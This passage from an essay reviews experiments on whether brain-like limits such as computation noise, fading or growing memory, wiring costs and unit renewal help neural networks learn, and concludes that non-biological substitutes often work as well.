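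Software generated all the noise in the artificial networks, not unreliable parts. Findling and Wyart also allow that apparent noise in the brain may be activity unrelated to the task, which need not be truly random. Their results therefore do not support medium dependence, the claim that cognition depends on the material that carries it out.

### Memories that fade or grow

Cohen and colleagues argued that a small working memory forces people to look for structure. The psychologist Elissa Newport suggested a similar reason why children learn languages better than adults do. According to her "less is more" hypothesis, children can take in only small pieces of speech at a time, which helps them find words and simple patterns first.

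Jeffrey Elman tested the idea in 1993 on recurrent networks that learned to predict the next word in a small artificial language. Training used the actual next word as the label and involved no reward. The language contained sentences with clauses inside them, such as "boys who chase dogs see girls". Networks learned its grammar better when their memory covered only a few words at first and grew during training. Training them on simple sentences first and gradually moving to complex ones also worked. Elman called this "starting small", and the study became a standard argument for the value of limits.

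Douglas Rohde and David Plaut reported in 1999 that the limit was unnecessary. In their simulations, networks with a full memory learned languages similar to Elman's when trained on complex sentences from the start. When they made the languages more like English by restricting which words make sense together, starting small made learning worse. Elman's result therefore seems to depend on details of his networks and training, and is poor evidence that language learning in general needs a limited memory.

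The question has returned because transformers learn grammar well with perfect access to every word in their context. Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, trained small transformers on about ten million words, roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years. In some models, a word had less influence the further back it was. Each of these was paired with a perfect-memory model that started from the same weights and saw the same text in the same order. The models again learned by predicting the next word.

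At first, stronger fading made the models' predictions worse. The models also began to make spelling mistakes, because the earlier parts of the current word had started to fade. Human memory keeps the last moment of speech almost intact, so Thamma and Heilbron added a buffer that preserved the most recent three to seven words perfectly. With this buffer and a strong enough decay, the models predicted text better than otherwise identical models without fading memory.

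They also did better on a grammar test made up of sentence pairs such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Fading memory raised the score by about 1 percentage point after training on the smaller collection and by 2.3 points after training on a collection ten times larger. Many of the gains were in rules that link nearby words, such as agreement between subject and verb.

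These effects are small. Text prediction improved by about as much as it varies between different sets of starting weights, and the improvement would have been hard to detect without the twins. The researchers also added the buffer only after the first version had failed, although they then repeated the result with several buffer sizes and rates of fading. The most likely explanation is that most grammatical links are between nearby words. Fading memory builds this pattern into the model, which would otherwise have to learn it. Thamma and Heilbron expect the benefit to shrink when models train on billions of words, since they can then learn the pattern from the text. We cannot tell from their experiment whether fading also pushed the models towards abstract rules, as Cohen and colleagues would expect.

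If the brain's limits make people read as they do, copying a limit should also make a model a better guide to human readers. People slow down at words they do not expect. Researchers measure how unexpected a word is for a model by its surprisal,

surprisal = −log₂(probability of the word)

so a word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1, and a word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3. The better these numbers predict how long people spend on each word, the more the model's expectations resemble theirs. Fading memory made the predictions worse, both for people who pressed a button to see each word and for people whose eye movements the experimenters recorded. The models with the more human memory learned the language slightly better but were less like human readers.

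Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried a wider range of limits in *Beyond Static and Linear*. Some of their models weakened or cut off distant words. In others, what a model retained depended on the words in between, as in theories where similar words interfere with each other in memory. They trained models of two sizes on collections of up to two billion tokens and compared them with six sets of reading times. The limits that depended on the words in between gave the best match, but no limited model matched the reading times significantly better than an ordinary transformer. This conflicts with some earlier studies, in which a preference for recent words improved the match.

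Bu and colleagues also revisited starting small. They cite a 2025 experiment by Mita and others, in which a transformer learned grammar better when a limit on its memory gradually relaxed. Thamma and Heilbron point out that most of that improvement came late in training, when the limit had largely relaxed. In Bu and colleagues' own tests, some models with a changing limit did better on grammar, but models with a fixed limit were better at predicting reading times. So there may be no single memory limit that both helps a transformer learn and makes it a better model of people.

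### Wiring costs and renewed units

Brains have limited room and energy for long connections. In 2023, Jascha Achterberg, Danyal Akarca and colleagues built this limit into recurrent networks by giving every unit a position in space and penalising long connections. They used labelled correct choices to train the networks on a task that required remembering the location of a goal and then choosing a step towards it. The networks developed clusters of closely connected units with a few links between clusters, and units with similar roles tended to lie near each other. Both features are common in the cortex. Networks with an ordinary connection penalty that did not depend on distance resembled the brain less.

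However, the networks without a wiring cost also learned the task, so the experiment gives no reason to think that remembering a goal requires a brain-like layout. It does help explain why brains have the layout they do, and it fits the resource-rational view that a system with limited resources will organise itself around those limits.

A limit on how long a unit keeps its role has a clearer effect on ability. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues showed in 2024 that standard networks can gradually lose the ability to learn. They trained networks on one task after another, mostly sorting labelled pictures. After enough tasks, the networks learned new ones much more slowly and poorly than they had at first. A simulated walking robot that learned from reward had the same problem when the friction of the ground kept changing.

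The remedy was to periodically give new random weights to a few of the least useful units. Networks treated this way kept learning. The method is a little like what happens in the brain, where nerve cells gain and lose connections throughout life. It also involves a kind of forgetting, since a reset unit loses whatever it had stored, but the network loses little because the chosen units contribute little. Keeping all the weights small also reduced the problem, without any counterpart to the turnover of cells.

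### From a benefit to a necessity

The table sets out each limit and the alternatives to it.

| Limit | Training signal | What improved | What worsened | Whether a non-biological substitute worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation noise | Reward | Combining symbols and switching levers without practice | Results on lever swaps the networks had practised | Dropout did in part for the symbols; practice with swaps did almost fully for the levers |
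| Memory that starts small | Next word | Grammar, in some experiments | Learning of more English-like languages, in Rohde and Plaut's simulations | Full memory from the start worked as well or better in those simulations |
| Fading memory with a short buffer | Next word | Prediction of text and grammar, slightly | Prediction of human reading times | More text probably would |
| Wiring cost | Labelled choices | Resemblance to the cortex | Little, since the networks still learned the task | An ordinary penalty on connections did in part |
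| Renewal of units | Labelled pictures, and reward in one case | Learning after many earlier tasks | Whatever the renewed units had stored | Keeping weights small did in part |

Findling and Wyart's symbol task provides the clearest argument that noise is not necessary. The best possible score, 91.9 per cent, comes from adding up the evidence without noise, a calculation any computer can carry out. Combining unfamiliar evidence therefore cannot require noise. The exact networks failed because adding up evidence was never useful during their training, and noise happened to make it useful.

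Other limits in the table also help by making up for experience that the training left out. A fading memory makes a model favor nearby words, which helps if it has been trained on too little text to learn that those words matter most. Noise helps a network whose training never included levers swapping. Evolution may have used such limits because an animal cannot wait to gather the experience itself, but a designer can also supply the missing assumption directly or add the missing cases to the training.

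Comparing two groups of networks cannot show that noise is necessary. If every noiseless network in the experiment fails, this shows only that one design fails after one kind of training, and another noiseless design may succeed. Showing that none could succeed would take a proof that covers all of them, like the theorem about world models.

Someone who thinks imperfections matter could still argue that they are useful in practice. A robot in a disaster area will meet conditions that no engineer thought to include in its training, and an easy way to make it more flexible might then help more than a perfect calculation for the wrong problem. Findling and Wyart's results are a good reason to try computation noise in such a robot, but an equally good reason to try dropout and more varied training, and to keep whichever works best in conditions that none of the robots has trained in.
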